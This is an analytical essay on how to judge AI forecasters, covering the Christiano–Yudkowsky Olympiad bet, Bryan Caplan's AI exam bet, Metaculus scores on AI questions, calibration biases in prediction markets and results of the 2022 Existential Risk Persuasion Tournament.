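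Christiano had set out detailed terms beforehand on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. The AI had to exist before the contest, keep to the time limit and earn gold from fully correct solutions alone. A company could grade its own entry if the result looked defensible. It could not report the best of a hundred attempts, but a hundred companies could make one attempt each. Both results met these terms, according to the companies' own descriptions. The market resolved to "yes", and a commenter on the original post reports that Christiano confirmed it.

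The mathematician Terence Tao declined to comment on any self-reported result whose method the company hadn't disclosed before the contest. He pointed out that a team leader can raise a team from bronze level to gold by giving hints, allowing more time or submitting only the best of six answers, and that a team that does badly can withdraw unnoticed. OpenAI could have kept quiet about a failure. That possibility matters for comparing the two companies, but less for this bet, which needed only one success by anyone.

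The 2025 problems happened to favour the AI models. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) uses difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the American team, who rates the hardest problems at 50. Five of the 2025 problems were rated 25 or less, which had happened in only one other year since 2000. The sixth was rated 50, and neither model solved it. If one of the five had been a hard problem, the same models might have scored only 28 points, the equivalent of four full solutions. According to Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities*, four full solutions had been enough for gold in only three of the previous ten years.

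Christiano's second prediction therefore favoured the correct outcome, that no AI would solve the hardest problem. Yudkowsky never gave a probability for this, so the result can't show which of them was the better forecaster.

### One bit of evidence

Yudkowsky gave the gold medal twice the probability that Christiano did, so the likelihood ratio is 2. Forecasters often express such ratios as base-2 logarithms, in bits, which makes this one bit. Someone who began with even odds between the two men should now favour Yudkowsky by two to one. A second independent result of the same size would make the odds four to one, and seven such results in total would make them 128 to one. If no AI had won gold, the ratio in Christiano's favour would have been 0.92/0.84, or about 1.1, which is an eighth of a bit.

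Collecting seven one-bit results would take many questions like this one, because only the unlikely outcome is worth a whole bit. Suppose that the two men disagreed in the same way about a long series of independent events, and that 16% was the true probability each time. Yudkowsky would gain one bit on 16% of the questions and lose 0.13 bits on the rest, for an average gain of 0.05 bits. He would need around 130 questions to reach a hundred to one. If they had instead said 33% and 67%, and 67% was right, about 20 questions would be enough. Christiano was uneasy about this feature of the bet, and wrote that he would have preferred his own probability to be nearer 50%.

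The result is almost no evidence of whether either man is well calibrated. Events given 16% should happen about one time in six, and events given 8% about one time in twelve, so a single surprise is compatible with perfect calibration for both. Both also put the probability of the event below 50%, even though it happened, as did most participants in a large forecasting tournament that year. Someone who knew nothing about AI or mathematics and said 50% would have a likelihood ratio of about 3 over Yudkowsky and 6 over Christiano.

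Even the two-to-one ratio may give Yudkowsky too much credit. His original wording required only that the "technical capability" exist by the end of 2025, which is easier to satisfy than winning gold with an AI built before the contest. Christiano said in 2025 that he would have given about 10% if companies had been allowed until December to attempt that year's problems. If Yudkowsky meant that event, the ratio was 1.6 to 1, or 0.7 bits.

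A commenter on the original post thought that doubling Yudkowsky's weight would be far too strong, because neither man had put much effort into the question. He suggested multiplying it by about 1.05, so that an onlooker would need about 95 such results to reach odds of a hundred to one. Christiano largely agreed, replying that the bet compared a few hours of his thinking with a few hours of Yudkowsky's, whereas people want to know whose model of AI is right. Christiano had already warned that the question had little bearing on whether AI progress is continuous, which is one of the subjects they disagree about most.

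The two objections apply to different uses of the ratio of 2. The ratio follows by simple arithmetic from the two stated probabilities, but it is much less useful as evidence about who will be right on the arrival of superhuman AI. Judging exactly how much less requires a view on how far each man's Olympiad estimate followed from his wider theory.

Christiano wrote three years in advance that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, so he couldn't later dismiss the result as irrelevant. That change in odds, from 1:3 to 2:3, means he was treating the medal as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2 on that question as well.

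### How people choose their bets

Christiano's first reaction in 2021 was that an AI gold medal at the Olympiad by 2025 was out of reach, but he raised his estimate within days after looking at old problems and medal thresholds. He later said he had started too low because people tend to overestimate how hard a task in their own field is for a machine, and because Yudkowsky had picked out the claim on which the two most disagreed.

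The second cause is a form of selection bias. Suppose a forecaster answers 20 questions, with random errors that are typically about ten percentage points in either direction. An opponent who knows the true probabilities and wants to bet on "yes" will choose the question on which she is furthest too low. On average, her answer to that one will be about 19 points below the truth, although her answers as a whole are neither too high nor too low. Losing that bet would make her look much worse than she is. (Christiano did not think this was the whole story. Public progress in AI mathematics had also been near the 90th percentile of what he expected.)

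Bettors can use the same freedom to build an impressive record. Barnett reports in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A* that the economist Bryan Caplan had won 24 bets in a row by early 2023. A run that long would be unlikely if his average chance of winning were below about 88%, since 0.88 multiplied by itself 24 times is roughly 5%. But the run doesn't show what probabilities Caplan himself assigned. He could have won the same bets while putting his chances at 75% or 99.9%, and been badly calibrated in either case.

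The odds a bettor accepts show only an upper or lower limit on the probability he assigns to an event. If he takes an even-money bet against it, he presumably thinks its probability is below 50%, but his estimate could be 45% or 1%. He also doesn't need any special insight to profit when the odds are generous. If a prediction market prices an event at 20% and someone offers him even money against it, he can rely on the market's estimate, win 80% of such bets and make an average profit of 60 cents per dollar staked.

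Caplan may have benefited from this. After he won a bet about Ted Cruz in 2016, a commenter at Econlib (2016) asked why his opponent had accepted far worse odds than a prediction market offered. The commenter suggested that people pay for the entertainment of betting against Caplan, as they do at a casino. Not all his opponents were careless, and some of the bets concerned dull, easily checked facts. Econlib's *I Lose a Bet with Bryan Caplan* describes one from 2011 about official education statistics. Caplan had forgotten when it ended, so the loser had to tell him he had won.

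### Caplan's bet on AI exams

In January 2023, shortly after ChatGPT got a D on one of Caplan's labour economics midterms, Caplan made a bet about AI with Matthew Barnett, who was then studying AI trends at the research group Epoch AI. Under the terms in *AI Bet!*, Barnett will choose an AI by January 30, 2029, and Caplan will grade its answers to Caplan's six most recent midterms. Barnett wins $500 if the AI gets an A or A− on at least five of them, and otherwise loses $500. If Barnett thinks an exam or its grading was unfair, he can appeal to another economist, Alex Tabarrok.

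Caplan argued from base rates. He estimated that at least 95% of new technologies promise far too much and deliver too little, and he saw no reason to treat AI as an exception. A reader replied that anyone who reasons like this will be right more than 95% of the time but will miss every technology that changes the world. Caplan's rule would win about 19 out of 20 bets at even odds. It could also be perfectly calibrated and still have no resolution, because it gives every technology the same chance of success.

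Within three months, GPT-4 took the same midterm and scored 73 out of 100, an A and the fourth-highest mark on the test. The model might have seen the answers in training, so Caplan gave it an exam from a course he had never taught before. *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* reports that it got the highest mark in the class. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan admitted that base rates had "clearly failed" him. He did not concede, though, because he still saw a 10–15% chance of winning by luck. The bet runs until 2029, so his winning streak has not formally ended, though it very likely will.

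Caplan also said that before GPT-4 he had expected a C in 2023, a B within three years and an even mix of As and Bs by 2029. This forecast is unusually specific for a public bet, but his original probability of at least five As on the six exams could still have been anywhere from 11% to 50%. If each exam were a separate coin toss between A and B, the chance would be 7/64, or 11%. But the same AI will take all six, and if it were equally likely to get six As or six Bs, the chance would be 50%.

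A single loss after 24 wins would not be strong evidence that Caplan is poorly calibrated in general, because someone whose bets each have a 96% chance of success should expect to lose one in 25. It would be stronger evidence about his judgment of AI, because his earlier wins on elections and education statistics depended on a different kind of knowledge.

The exam bet alone is not enough to credit Barnett with reliable foresight about AI, and it makes him look more consistently optimistic about AI progress than he has been. In 2022 he and a colleague, Tamay Besiroglu, offered an even-odds bet to people who expected rapid progress. According to *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, they bet that no more than one of a list of milestones would occur by the start of 2026. The list included very high scores on two standard tests and a training run on hardware worth $1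 billion. One of them later wrote on the same market that his timelines had been "simply too long", and that extrapolating existing trends would have shown the pair were likely to lose.

### Whether Yudkowsky has a forecasting record

A few months after the Olympiad predictions, people who follow AI safety argued at length about how much to trust Yudkowsky, who has said that advanced AI is almost certain to kill everyone. Garfinkel (2022), in *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates*, calls Yudkowsky's record of technological forecasts "at best fairly mixed" and says he tends to hold dramatic views with too much confidence. Garfinkel cites Yudkowsky's early predictions that nanotechnology would soon cause human extinction and that Yudkowsky's own team could build artificial general intelligence before 2010. He worried that newcomers were deferring to Yudkowsky because he was famous.

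Other, stricter critics argued that only a long series of scored forecasts amounts to a track record, and that Yudkowsky claimed to have anticipated events well while offering few predictions that anyone could score. They considered bets better than nothing, but less informative than a series of stated probabilities.

Yudkowsky's defenders replied that hardly anyone in the field meets this standard. One of them estimated that even a hundred scored forecasts about AI benchmarks would supply only 1% to 10% of the evidence for judging somebody's reasoning about artificial general intelligence. Yudkowsky thinks near-term progress is mostly unpredictable, so on his view a mediocre score on such forecasts would be weak evidence about his larger claims. The same defender said he would change his mind if somebody else predicted AI progress very accurately for several years, because that would show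 it was predictable.

Yudkowsky's defenders also accused the critics of using two standards. They argued that he has almost no record, and so can't have a bad one, if only scored forecasts count, and that if old essays and debates count too, so must what he got right, such as taking AI seriously decades before most people did. Some added that anyone who thinks about a new subject early will have a mixed record. Critics replied that an original thinker may be worth reading even if his probabilities deserve no extra weight.

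Garfinkel describes the evidence in the post as "some cherry-picked examples", so readers can't calculate a success rate from it. But the examples can still be evidence against a claim of near-certainty. If Yudkowsky had been 95% sure of three predictions that failed, we would expect three failures only if he had made about sixty predictions with that confidence. This supports Garfinkel's modest conclusion that people shouldn't give a probability extra weight just because it is Yudkowsky's, but not the stronger claim that his forecasts are worse than other people's, which would require scoring them all on the same questions.

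More bets would help, but Yudkowsky's central prediction makes them hard to arrange. He and Christiano looked for claims that Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, so that he too would risk losing a lot of credit if they came true, but they found none they could settle before the end of the world. Yudkowsky had named several events he thought were likelier on Christiano's view than on his own, including the world economy doubling over a four-year period before AI ends the world. Christiano was happy to bet on such rapid growth, but he pointed out that Yudkowsky could hardly win before 2045 unless the world ended, in which case he would collect his winnings only just before the end.

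## Metaculus forecasts and market prices on AI questions

Christiano and Yudkowsky each gave a single probability for the Olympiad medal. Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, has recorded far more forecasts. By 2023, it had resolved 64 yes/no questions about AI, on which 2,052 users had made 10,497 forecasts.

Metaculus users stake no money, although some tournaments pay prizes. The platform scores their forecasts and pools them in two ways. The Community Prediction is a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts. The Metaculus Prediction gives more weight to people with good records and then "extremises" the result, moving it away from 50%, for example from 70% to 78%. Extremising helps if the pooled forecasts are too close to 50% and makes them worse if they are already too far from it.

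### The AI record in 2023

In March 2023, *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* reported that the community's average Brier score on AI questions was 0.237. It called this close to random, because a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. Metaculus replied that the figure covered only some of its AI questions, and published scores for all 64 yes/no questions and 88 numerical ones.

| | Yes/no questions (Brier score) | Numerical questions (CRPS) |
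|---|---|---|
| Community Prediction | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Metaculus Prediction | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| Uninformed forecast | 0.25 | 0.172 |

Metaculus argued that the community's Brier score of 0.207 can be good if the questions are hard. For example, a calibrated forecaster who says 40% expects a score of 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. In a simulation that assumed the community was perfectly calibrated, it scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. The record is so far compatible with perfect calibration, but 64 questions are too few to rule out moderate miscalibration.

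The community's score of 0.207 probably reflects some knowledge, because someone guessing at random would be unlikely to match it. A guesser who chose 30% or 70% for each question by tossing a coin would expect a score of 0.29, and would need to favour the right side on at least 46 of the 64 questions to do as well as the community. The chance of that is about one in 3,000 if the questions are independent. It rises to around 5% with an average correlation of only 0.05, because the 64 questions are then equivalent to about 15 independent ones.

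The Metaculus community may not have known much about these questions, though. About 36.5% of the yes/no AI questions in the March analysis had resolved "yes". A forecaster who gave that probability every time would have scored 0.232, slightly better than the community's 0.237, although nobody knew the base rate beforehand. The Metaculus Prediction scored 0.168 on the platform's own count for the same category, so the pooling method made more difference than the choice between 0.237 and 0.207.

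The community did better on numerical questions, such as when something will happen or how high a score will be. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) extends the Brier score to these questions by applying it to the forecast probability that the answer falls below each possible threshold and averaging the results. The community's CRPS was 44% lower than that of a forecast spreading probability evenly over the allowed range, whereas on yes/no questions it beat the uninformed forecast by only 17%. The community was overconfident on the numerical questions where it did worst. Extremising made those errors larger, which helps explain why the Metaculus Prediction lost its advantage there.

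These scores date from 2023 and don't cover AI progress since then. The questions also covered laws, company strategy and the popularity of research fields, and Metaculus warned that a good average across them doesn't guarantee accuracy on any one AI question. Its track-record page let readers select AI questions and recalculate the scores as more of them resolved.

In 2024, Metaculus' *Comparing Forecasting Track Records for AI Benchmarking and Beyond* proposed correcting for logical relationships between questions by giving each of N related questions a weight of log₂(N+1)/(N+1). Six questions about whether one quantity will pass six different thresholds then count as 2.4 questions in total. Metaculus admits that the right weights are partly a matter of judgment.

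### Too slow on benchmarks, too fast on computing power

In 2023, the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy published a study of whether Metaculus forecasters had expected AI to progress faster or slower than it did, which an average score doesn't show. Open Philanthropy had commissioned 111 AI questions from Metaculus in 2019, and 69 had clear answers by June 2023. For each of the 69, the study compared the true value with the forecast distribution. If forecasts are unbiased and calibrated, a tenth of true values should fall below the forecast's 10th percentile, half below its median, and so on.

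The 69 answers showed no overall bias because two kinds of error cancelled out. The forecasters had underestimated AI's scores on benchmarks (standard tests of what models can do) and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. An investor who expected fast progress on every measure would have been more accurate than the forecasters on benchmarks but less accurate on the other measures.

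The study suggests that AI's test results may have improved faster than its effects on the world grew, but it also gives reasons to doubt some of the measures. One set of questions used a ranking of supercomputers, many of which run physical simulations and have little to do with AI. Counts of new papers over six months may depend mostly on conference deadlines. An earlier analysis from July 2021 covered 64 AI questions and found weak evidence that Metaculus users expected faster progress than occurred, so the direction of the bias seems to depend on which questions one includes.

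About 70% of the forecasts beat an even spread over the allowed range. But the average log score was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all numerical questions on the site (an even spread scores zero, and higher is better). Forecasts that closed about two years before resolution were not clearly worse than those that closed less than a year before. That is mildly encouraging, but two years is short compared with the decades that some AI forecasts cover.

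### What a market price measures

Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2004) explain in *Prediction Markets* that reading a 30-cent price as a 30% probability assumes traders are risk neutral, meaning they care only about their average profit. Prices for a set of contracts on whether a candidate will win 48%, 49% or 50% of the vote reveal almost the whole probability distribution of the vote share, rather than a single probability.

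The evidence that prediction markets are accurate is good but mostly covers short-term forecasts. In the week before four American presidential elections, prices on the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small exchange at the University of Iowa, missed the parties' vote shares by an average of about 1.5 percentage points, compared with 2.1 for the final Gallup polls. The market's errors were larger months before the elections. A newer market in economic statistics predicted them about as well as the average forecast of some 50 professional forecasters.

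Wolfers and Zitzewitz mention that a price can differ from the probability of an event if the event changes how much traders value money. This exception matters more for AI than for elections. Suppose a contract pays $1 if AI makes everyone rich. A dollar would be worth less to a trader in that world, so if she thinks the chance is 30%, she should pay less than 30 cents for the contract. A contract that pays out on human extinction is worth even less to her, because she wouldn't be alive to collect.

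Manski (2004) showed in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets* that the price need not equal traders' average belief, even when they are risk neutral. Suppose 100 traders have $1 each, a "yes" contract costs 25 cents and a "no" contract costs 75 cents. Traders who think the event has more than a 25% chance spend their dollar on "yes", and the rest spend theirs on "no". Every "yes" contract needs a matching "no". If 25 traders buy "yes", they get four contracts each, or 100 in total, and the other 75 get 1⅓ "no" contracts each, also 100 in total. If 40 traders wanted "yes" at that price, there would be too few "no" contracts to match, and the price of "yes" would rise.

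The price p therefore settles where a share p of the traders have beliefs above it, which gives little information about how far their beliefs are from the price. At a price of 25%, the quarter of traders who buy might all be nearly certain of the event while the others think its probability is just under 25%, which makes the average belief almost 44%. Or the buyers might be barely above 25% and the others near zero, for an average of about 6%. In general, the average belief can lie anywhere between p² and 2p − p².

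Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006) answered in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities* that prices are usually close to traders' average beliefs under a broad class of models. The economics blog *Marginal Revolution* had already called Manski's argument a red herring. In *More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004), it pointed out that supporters of these markets claim that prices predict events well, and that Manski had not shown that another way of pooling information predicts better. Manski did suggest an alternative, asking people for their probabilities and rewarding them by a proper scoring rule, which is close to what Metaculus does.

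Researchers can test the calibration of prices without knowing what any trader believes, as the blog correctly notes. Manski's argument still matters for judging the traders, because they may be poorly calibrated even when prices are well calibrated, such as when 25-cent contracts pay out 25% of the time.

### Prices years before the answer

Most questions about advanced AI have distant closing dates, and market prices tend to be less reliable long before a question closes. Page and Clemen (2013), in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, examined about 513,000 trades in 1,787 markets on the exchange Intrade. When a contract cost 20 cents, the event happened 15.3% of the time, and when it cost 80 cents, 87.4% of the time. Prices were too close to 50 cents, especially more than 100 days before closing. The error was also larger in political markets, where the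 frequencies at the same two prices were 10.9% and 92.8%.

Page and Clemen explain the bias by the delay before contracts pay. Suppose traders want a 10% return for tying up their money until then. When "yes" costs 80 cents, a trader will buy it only if she puts its probability above 88%. She will buy "no", at 20 cents, only if she puts the probability of "yes" below 78%. The delay therefore keeps out potential "yes" buyers with beliefs between 80% and 88%, and potential "no" buyers with beliefs between 78% and 80%. The first group is usually larger, so the price of "yes" falls towards 50 cents. When "yes" costs 20 cents, the reverse happens and its price rises.

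Over several years this effect can stop trade altogether. Suppose a contract on an AI milestone resolves in five years and "yes" trades at 20 cents. A trader who is certain the milestone won't happen could buy "no" for 80 cents and collect $1 at the end. But 80 cents in a bank at 5% interest would grow to $1.02. Unless the exchange pays interest or she expects to sell early at a profit, she has no reason to bet, and the price can stay at 20 cents even if every informed person thinks it should be zero.

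Studies of today's exchanges find a similar pattern, with exceptions. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, analysed 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket up to the end of 2025. Le fitted a slope that relates the log odds in the price to the log odds of the event. A slope of 1 means the two match, and a higher one means prices are too close to 50 cents. On Kalshi the average slope was 0.99 in the last hour before closing and 1.32 when closing was more than a month away. At the higher slope, with no other bias, a price of 20 cents corresponds to a 14% chance and 80 cents to 86%, very near what Page and Clemen found on a different exchange years earlier. Le also cites two 2025 studies, one by Bürgi and colleagues and one by Reichenbach and Walther, which found that prices on such exchanges are informative but biased.

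The size of the bias varies by subject. According to Le, a political contract priced at 70 cents a week before closing corresponds to a probability of about 83%, while entertainment contracts were close to calibrated even more than a month ahead. Le's six categories do not include AI, so the study does not show how to correct an AI price. Le also found that about half of the variation in the slopes was noise, after allowing for many trades concerning the same event.

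Sports contracts can behave differently. *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (Moshrefi, 2026) examined 23 million trades on Kalshi and found near-perfect calibration in the middle of a contract's life but clear errors near its close. Parlays, which pay only if several results all come true, cost more than the prices of the separate results implied, and the excess grew with the number of results. A market price for several AI milestones together might also be too high, even if the price for each one is fair.

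### Questions that close early

Suppose a forecaster gives each of 100 AI milestones a median waiting time of five years, and she is exactly right. Suppose also that each milestone that hasn't arrived yet has the same chance of arriving every year. Waiting times then follow an exponential distribution, and the chance that a milestone hasn't arrived after t years is 2^(−t/5). After two years this is 76%, so about 24 of the 100 milestones should have arrived.

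A reviewer who looks only at those 24 milestones will find that they took a little less than one year on average, although the forecaster had predicted five. Her forecast will seem far too slow because the reviewer has left out the 76 milestones that would show she was right.

A rival forecaster who gave each milestone a median of one year would look much better in the same review. The table shows the average Brier scores for both sets of forecasts, after converting each forecast into the probability that the milestone happens within two years.

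| Forecaster | Probability within two years | Score on the 24 that happened | Score on all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median of five years (correct) | 24% | 0.57 | 0.18 |
| Median of one year | 75% | 0.06 | 0.44 |

Metaculus calls this the "Early Closer Problem". Its example is a ten-year tournament of 100 questions, each asking whether an event with a true probability of 20% will happen before 2034. About two events happen each year. Until the tenth year, every resolved question has the answer "yes", so a forecaster who says 50% outscores one who correctly says 20%. The better forecaster takes the lead only when the remaining 80 questions resolve "no".

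Metaculus's remedy is to leave each question out of the ranking until its scheduled closing date, even if its answer is already known. Permanently excluding questions that close early would produce the opposite bias, because only those with late answers would remain. When Metaculus described the problem in 2024, its public leaderboard still included questions that had closed early. If forecasters have given a full distribution of dates, reviewers can score every question without waiting, including the open ones, by using the probability each forecaster gave to the event having happened by now.

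This bias could affect Metaculus's record on AI questions. In March 2023, only 50 of the 199 questions in its AI category had resolved, and the category's average scheduled resolution date was 2050. Many of the 50 had short deadlines, so the bias may have been small. It will grow as more long-dated questions resolve early because the event in question has occurred.

One open Metaculus question is when someone will devise, test and publicly announce the first general AI system. The median forecast has moved since the question opened, and in late July 2026 it was October 2032, according to Metaculus's list of questions. If the waiting time is exponentially distributed, that median implies about a 20% chance that the system arrives by July 2028. An arrival by then would make people who gave early dates look brilliant and people who said 2050 look foolish. If the system hasn't arrived by then,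 the question will stay open, and few people will go back and credit those who said 2050.

Time passing without an event provides only a little evidence. If one forecaster's median is five years and another's is 20, the event happening within two years favours the first forecaster by a likelihood ratio of 3.6, while two years without it favours the second by only 1.2.

Changes in the median are also easy to misread. Someone who holds the July 2026 forecast has a median of October 2032. If nothing has happened by July 2028 and she keeps the same estimate of the yearly chance, her median will be October 2034. Critics may accuse her of postponing her prediction, but she hasn't changed her mind. To keep her median at October 2032, she would have to raise the yearly chance from about 11% to 15%. When the median moves towards a date that somebody gave years ago, other people now agree with him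 more, but this doesn't show that he was right.

### Opening forecasts and closing forecasts

Forecasts change while a question is open, so a forecaster's score depends on when it is measured. Suppose Ann says 70% on the first day and never changes her forecast. Ben says 30% until newspapers report that the event is about to happen, then says 99%. The event happens. At opening, Ann scores 0.09 and Ben scores 0.49. At closing, Ann still scores 0.09, but Ben's score has improved to 0.0001 because he followed the news. If he changed his forecast four-fifths of the way through, his average score over the whole period is 0.39.

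Metaculus scores depended heavily on when the forecasts were scored. In 2023 the track-record page used the forecast at resolution by default, which gave the community a Brier score of 0.092 across all subjects. The score was 0.126 when averaged over the whole time that questions were open, according to a comment on *Exploring Metaculus community predictions*. On AI questions the community scored 0.198 at resolution and 0.254 a year before resolution, which is slightly worse than forecasting 50% every time. Only 13 AI questions had been open that long, while the score at resolution covered 46, so part of the gap may come from the different questions.

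"At closing" can also mean different things. Open Philanthropy scored forecasts when questions closed, which for some was about two years before the answer was known, so those were real predictions. A closing forecast on a question that stays open until the day of the event may be little more than a summary of that day's news.

Choosing earlier forecasts by counting back from the day of the event favours exaggeration, as in the simulation by Lerch and colleagues. If a breakthrough has a 10% chance of happening each year, a forecaster who says 10% every January has an average Brier score (lower is better) of 0.81 on the Januaries before breakthroughs, but 0.09 across all Januaries.

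It is better to fix the scoring dates before anyone knows the answer. In a 2024 tournament for AI forecasting programs, Metaculus opened each question for 24 hours and scored only the final forecast. All the programs therefore had nearly the same news, and none could improve its score by waiting for the event. For a question about 2040, reviewers could announce when the question opens that they will score the forecasts standing on the first day of each year.

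## The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, scored three years later

The Forecasting Research Institute, whose chief scientist is the psychologist Philip Tetlock, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. It chose the forecasters, the questions and most of the scoring dates before anyone knew the answers. The 169 participants forecast 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and related subjects, with horizons from two years to the end of the century. By mid-2025, 38 questions had resolved.

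About half the participants were superforecasters and half were experts on the risks in question. (*Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, while a 2025 announcement by the Forecasting Research Institute reports 89 superforecasters and 80 experts.) Superforecasters mostly earn the title on questions about world politics that resolve within two years. The experts typically worked in universities, research laboratories or think tanks.

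*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the tournament's stages. Participants first forecast alone, then joined online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. Later, each group of superforecasters merged with a group of experts, debated the questions again and submitted new individual forecasts. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. One participant later recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single initial forecast.

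Rewards for accuracy fail on questions about human extinction for the same reason that market contracts do. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* discusses whether this could have lowered the superforecasters' estimates. As a partial substitute, the organisers paid bonuses to people who wrote persuasive arguments and accurately predicted other participants' forecasts.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the median superforecaster put it at 9%. For extinction, the figures were 6% and 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI. Four months of argument changed few minds, so the organisers hoped that the short-range questions would eventually help show which group to trust more.

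### Near parity on 38 questions

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were about equally accurate overall. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed in accuracy by 0.18 standard deviations, roughly the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and that difference could easily be chance. Well-educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, around the 3rd percentile.

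This is weaker evidence of equal skill than it seems. The 38 questions concerned AI, climate technology, biological weapons and nuclear weapons. If these four topics were unrelated and had about the same number of questions each, with a correlation of 0.3 between questions on the same topic, the 38 would be equivalent to about 11 independent questions. With that many questions, if two forecasters' probabilities typically differed by ten percentage points, MacKay's rule implies that chance could easily move the gap between their Brier scores by 0.03. Being ten points out on every question adds only 0.01 to a forecaster's score. One group could therefore have been noticeably better without a detectable difference in scores.

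Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat the simple rules of predicting no change and extending the current trend. The Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly.

When little happens, a rule that always predicts "no change" can score better than a forecaster whose probabilities are correct. Suppose there are 20 independent events, each with a true probability of 5%. There is a 36% chance that none of them happens. In that case the rule, which assigns 0% to every event, gets a perfect Brier score, and a forecaster who correctly assigns 5% to each scores slightly worse. If even one event happens, the forecaster scores better than the rule. So scoring worse than "no change" over three years doesn't show that the participants' small probabilities were too high.

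Pooling forecasts improved accuracy more than expertise did. The participants' median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, which would put it near the 84th percentile if accuracy followed a bell curve. There was weak evidence that the median beat a forecast of no change, but no evidence that it beat a forecast that extended the past trend.

### Four surprises about AI

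Both groups expected much less AI progress than occurred. In three of the questions, they forecast the best score any model would reach on a standard test by June 2025. MATH consists of competition mathematics problems, MMLU of multiple-choice questions across dozens of academic subjects, and QuALITY of questions about long passages of text. The table shows the probability each group gave to each outcome, and the likelihood ratio in the experts' favour.

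| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal standard at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average probability | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

The averages agree with those the Institute published. On the Olympiad, the experts were close to Christiano's 8%, and the superforecasters were well below it.

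Because a score can fall anywhere on a scale, the figures for the three tests most plausibly mean the probability of a score at least as high as the actual one. As in Open Philanthropy's study, a calibrated forecaster's figures should be spread evenly from 0% to 100%. The superforecasters' three figures are all at or below 20.1%. A calibrated forecaster would get three figures that low only 0.8% of the time if the tests were independent, and about 20% of the time if the scores always rose and fell together. For the experts, whose highest figure is 43.5%, the corresponding chances are 8% and 44%.

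The superforecasters therefore look overconfident that progress would be slow, unless the results were so closely correlated that they count as almost a single event. The experts' three figures are consistent with good calibration in either case, but are too few to establish it.

### Whether the experts understood AI better

All four outcomes favour the experts. Multiplying the likelihood ratios gives about 65 to 1. This looks like overwhelming evidence that the experts understood AI better than the superforecasters did.

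But by the same arithmetic, someone who knew nothing about AI and answered 50% to every question would beat the experts by 31 to 1. Any lean towards fast progress improved a forecaster's score on all four questions.

The four outcomes also had much the same cause, because companies trained language models that were better at reasoning in general, and those models could do well on all four tests. With a correlation of 0.5 between them, four outcomes are equivalent to 1.6 independent ones, and shrinking the logarithm of the combined ratio in proportion reduces the ratio from 65 to about 5. With a correlation of 0.8, it falls to a little over 3. Both correlations are guesses and the shrinking is an approximation, but any plausible version leaves a small fraction of the original 65.

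These four may not represent all the AI questions either. The 38 resolved questions included indicators of AI progress other than the benchmarks, and the averages of 9.7% and 24.6% exclude those indicators. This could matter because the forecasters in Open Philanthropy's study were too cautious about benchmarks and too bold about computing power.

The climate questions suggest a different explanation for the experts' success. Superforecasters and experts were both too optimistic about two climate technologies, the experts more so. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide directly from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

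So on all six questions the experts expected faster technological progress than the superforecasters did. They came closer where technology advanced quickly and did worse where it advanced slowly. People who choose to work on a technology may simply expect more of it than outsiders do. That habit alone would produce this pattern, without any special insight into AI. (Six questions can't prove that this is the explanation, especially since the specialists in AI and in climate were mostly different people.)

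How the experts were recruited may have added to the lean. According to a commenter on the 2023 announcement, about 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members had worried about advanced AI for years. Another commenter puts the dropout rates at 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters, and suggests that the experts who joined such an unusual project were already open to unorthodox beliefs. The results are therefore weaker evidence about AI researchers in general than about those willing to spend months on a tournament about existential risk.

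Some evidence from outside the tournament supports the experts. From 2021 to 2023 the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt tracked forecasts of benchmark scores. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that forecasts by both AI experts and superforecasters were far too low at first. By the second year machine learning researchers had improved, while superforecasters continued to underestimate progress. Steinhardt's own forecasts from mid-2022 did well a year later, when the actual MATH score fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution and the MMLU score at the 66th.

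Steinhardt based part of the comparison on the tournament's own forecasts for MATH and MMLU, so counting it as a second confirmation would use the same evidence twice. His results do suggest that people who follow a field closely can correct their errors within a year when they get quick feedback.

The experts in this tournament seem to have had a better idea of how fast benchmark scores would rise, so it seems fair to give their next benchmark forecasts somewhat more weight. Extending that extra weight to their estimates of extinction would be a mistake without further evidence.

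### From short-range accuracy to distant risks

The organisers compared each participant's accuracy on the 38 questions with that person's estimates of long-term risk. They sorted people into four groups by accuracy and also calculated correlations, which were all close to zero and not statistically significant. More accurate forecasters were not noticeably more or less worried about long-term risk than less accurate ones.

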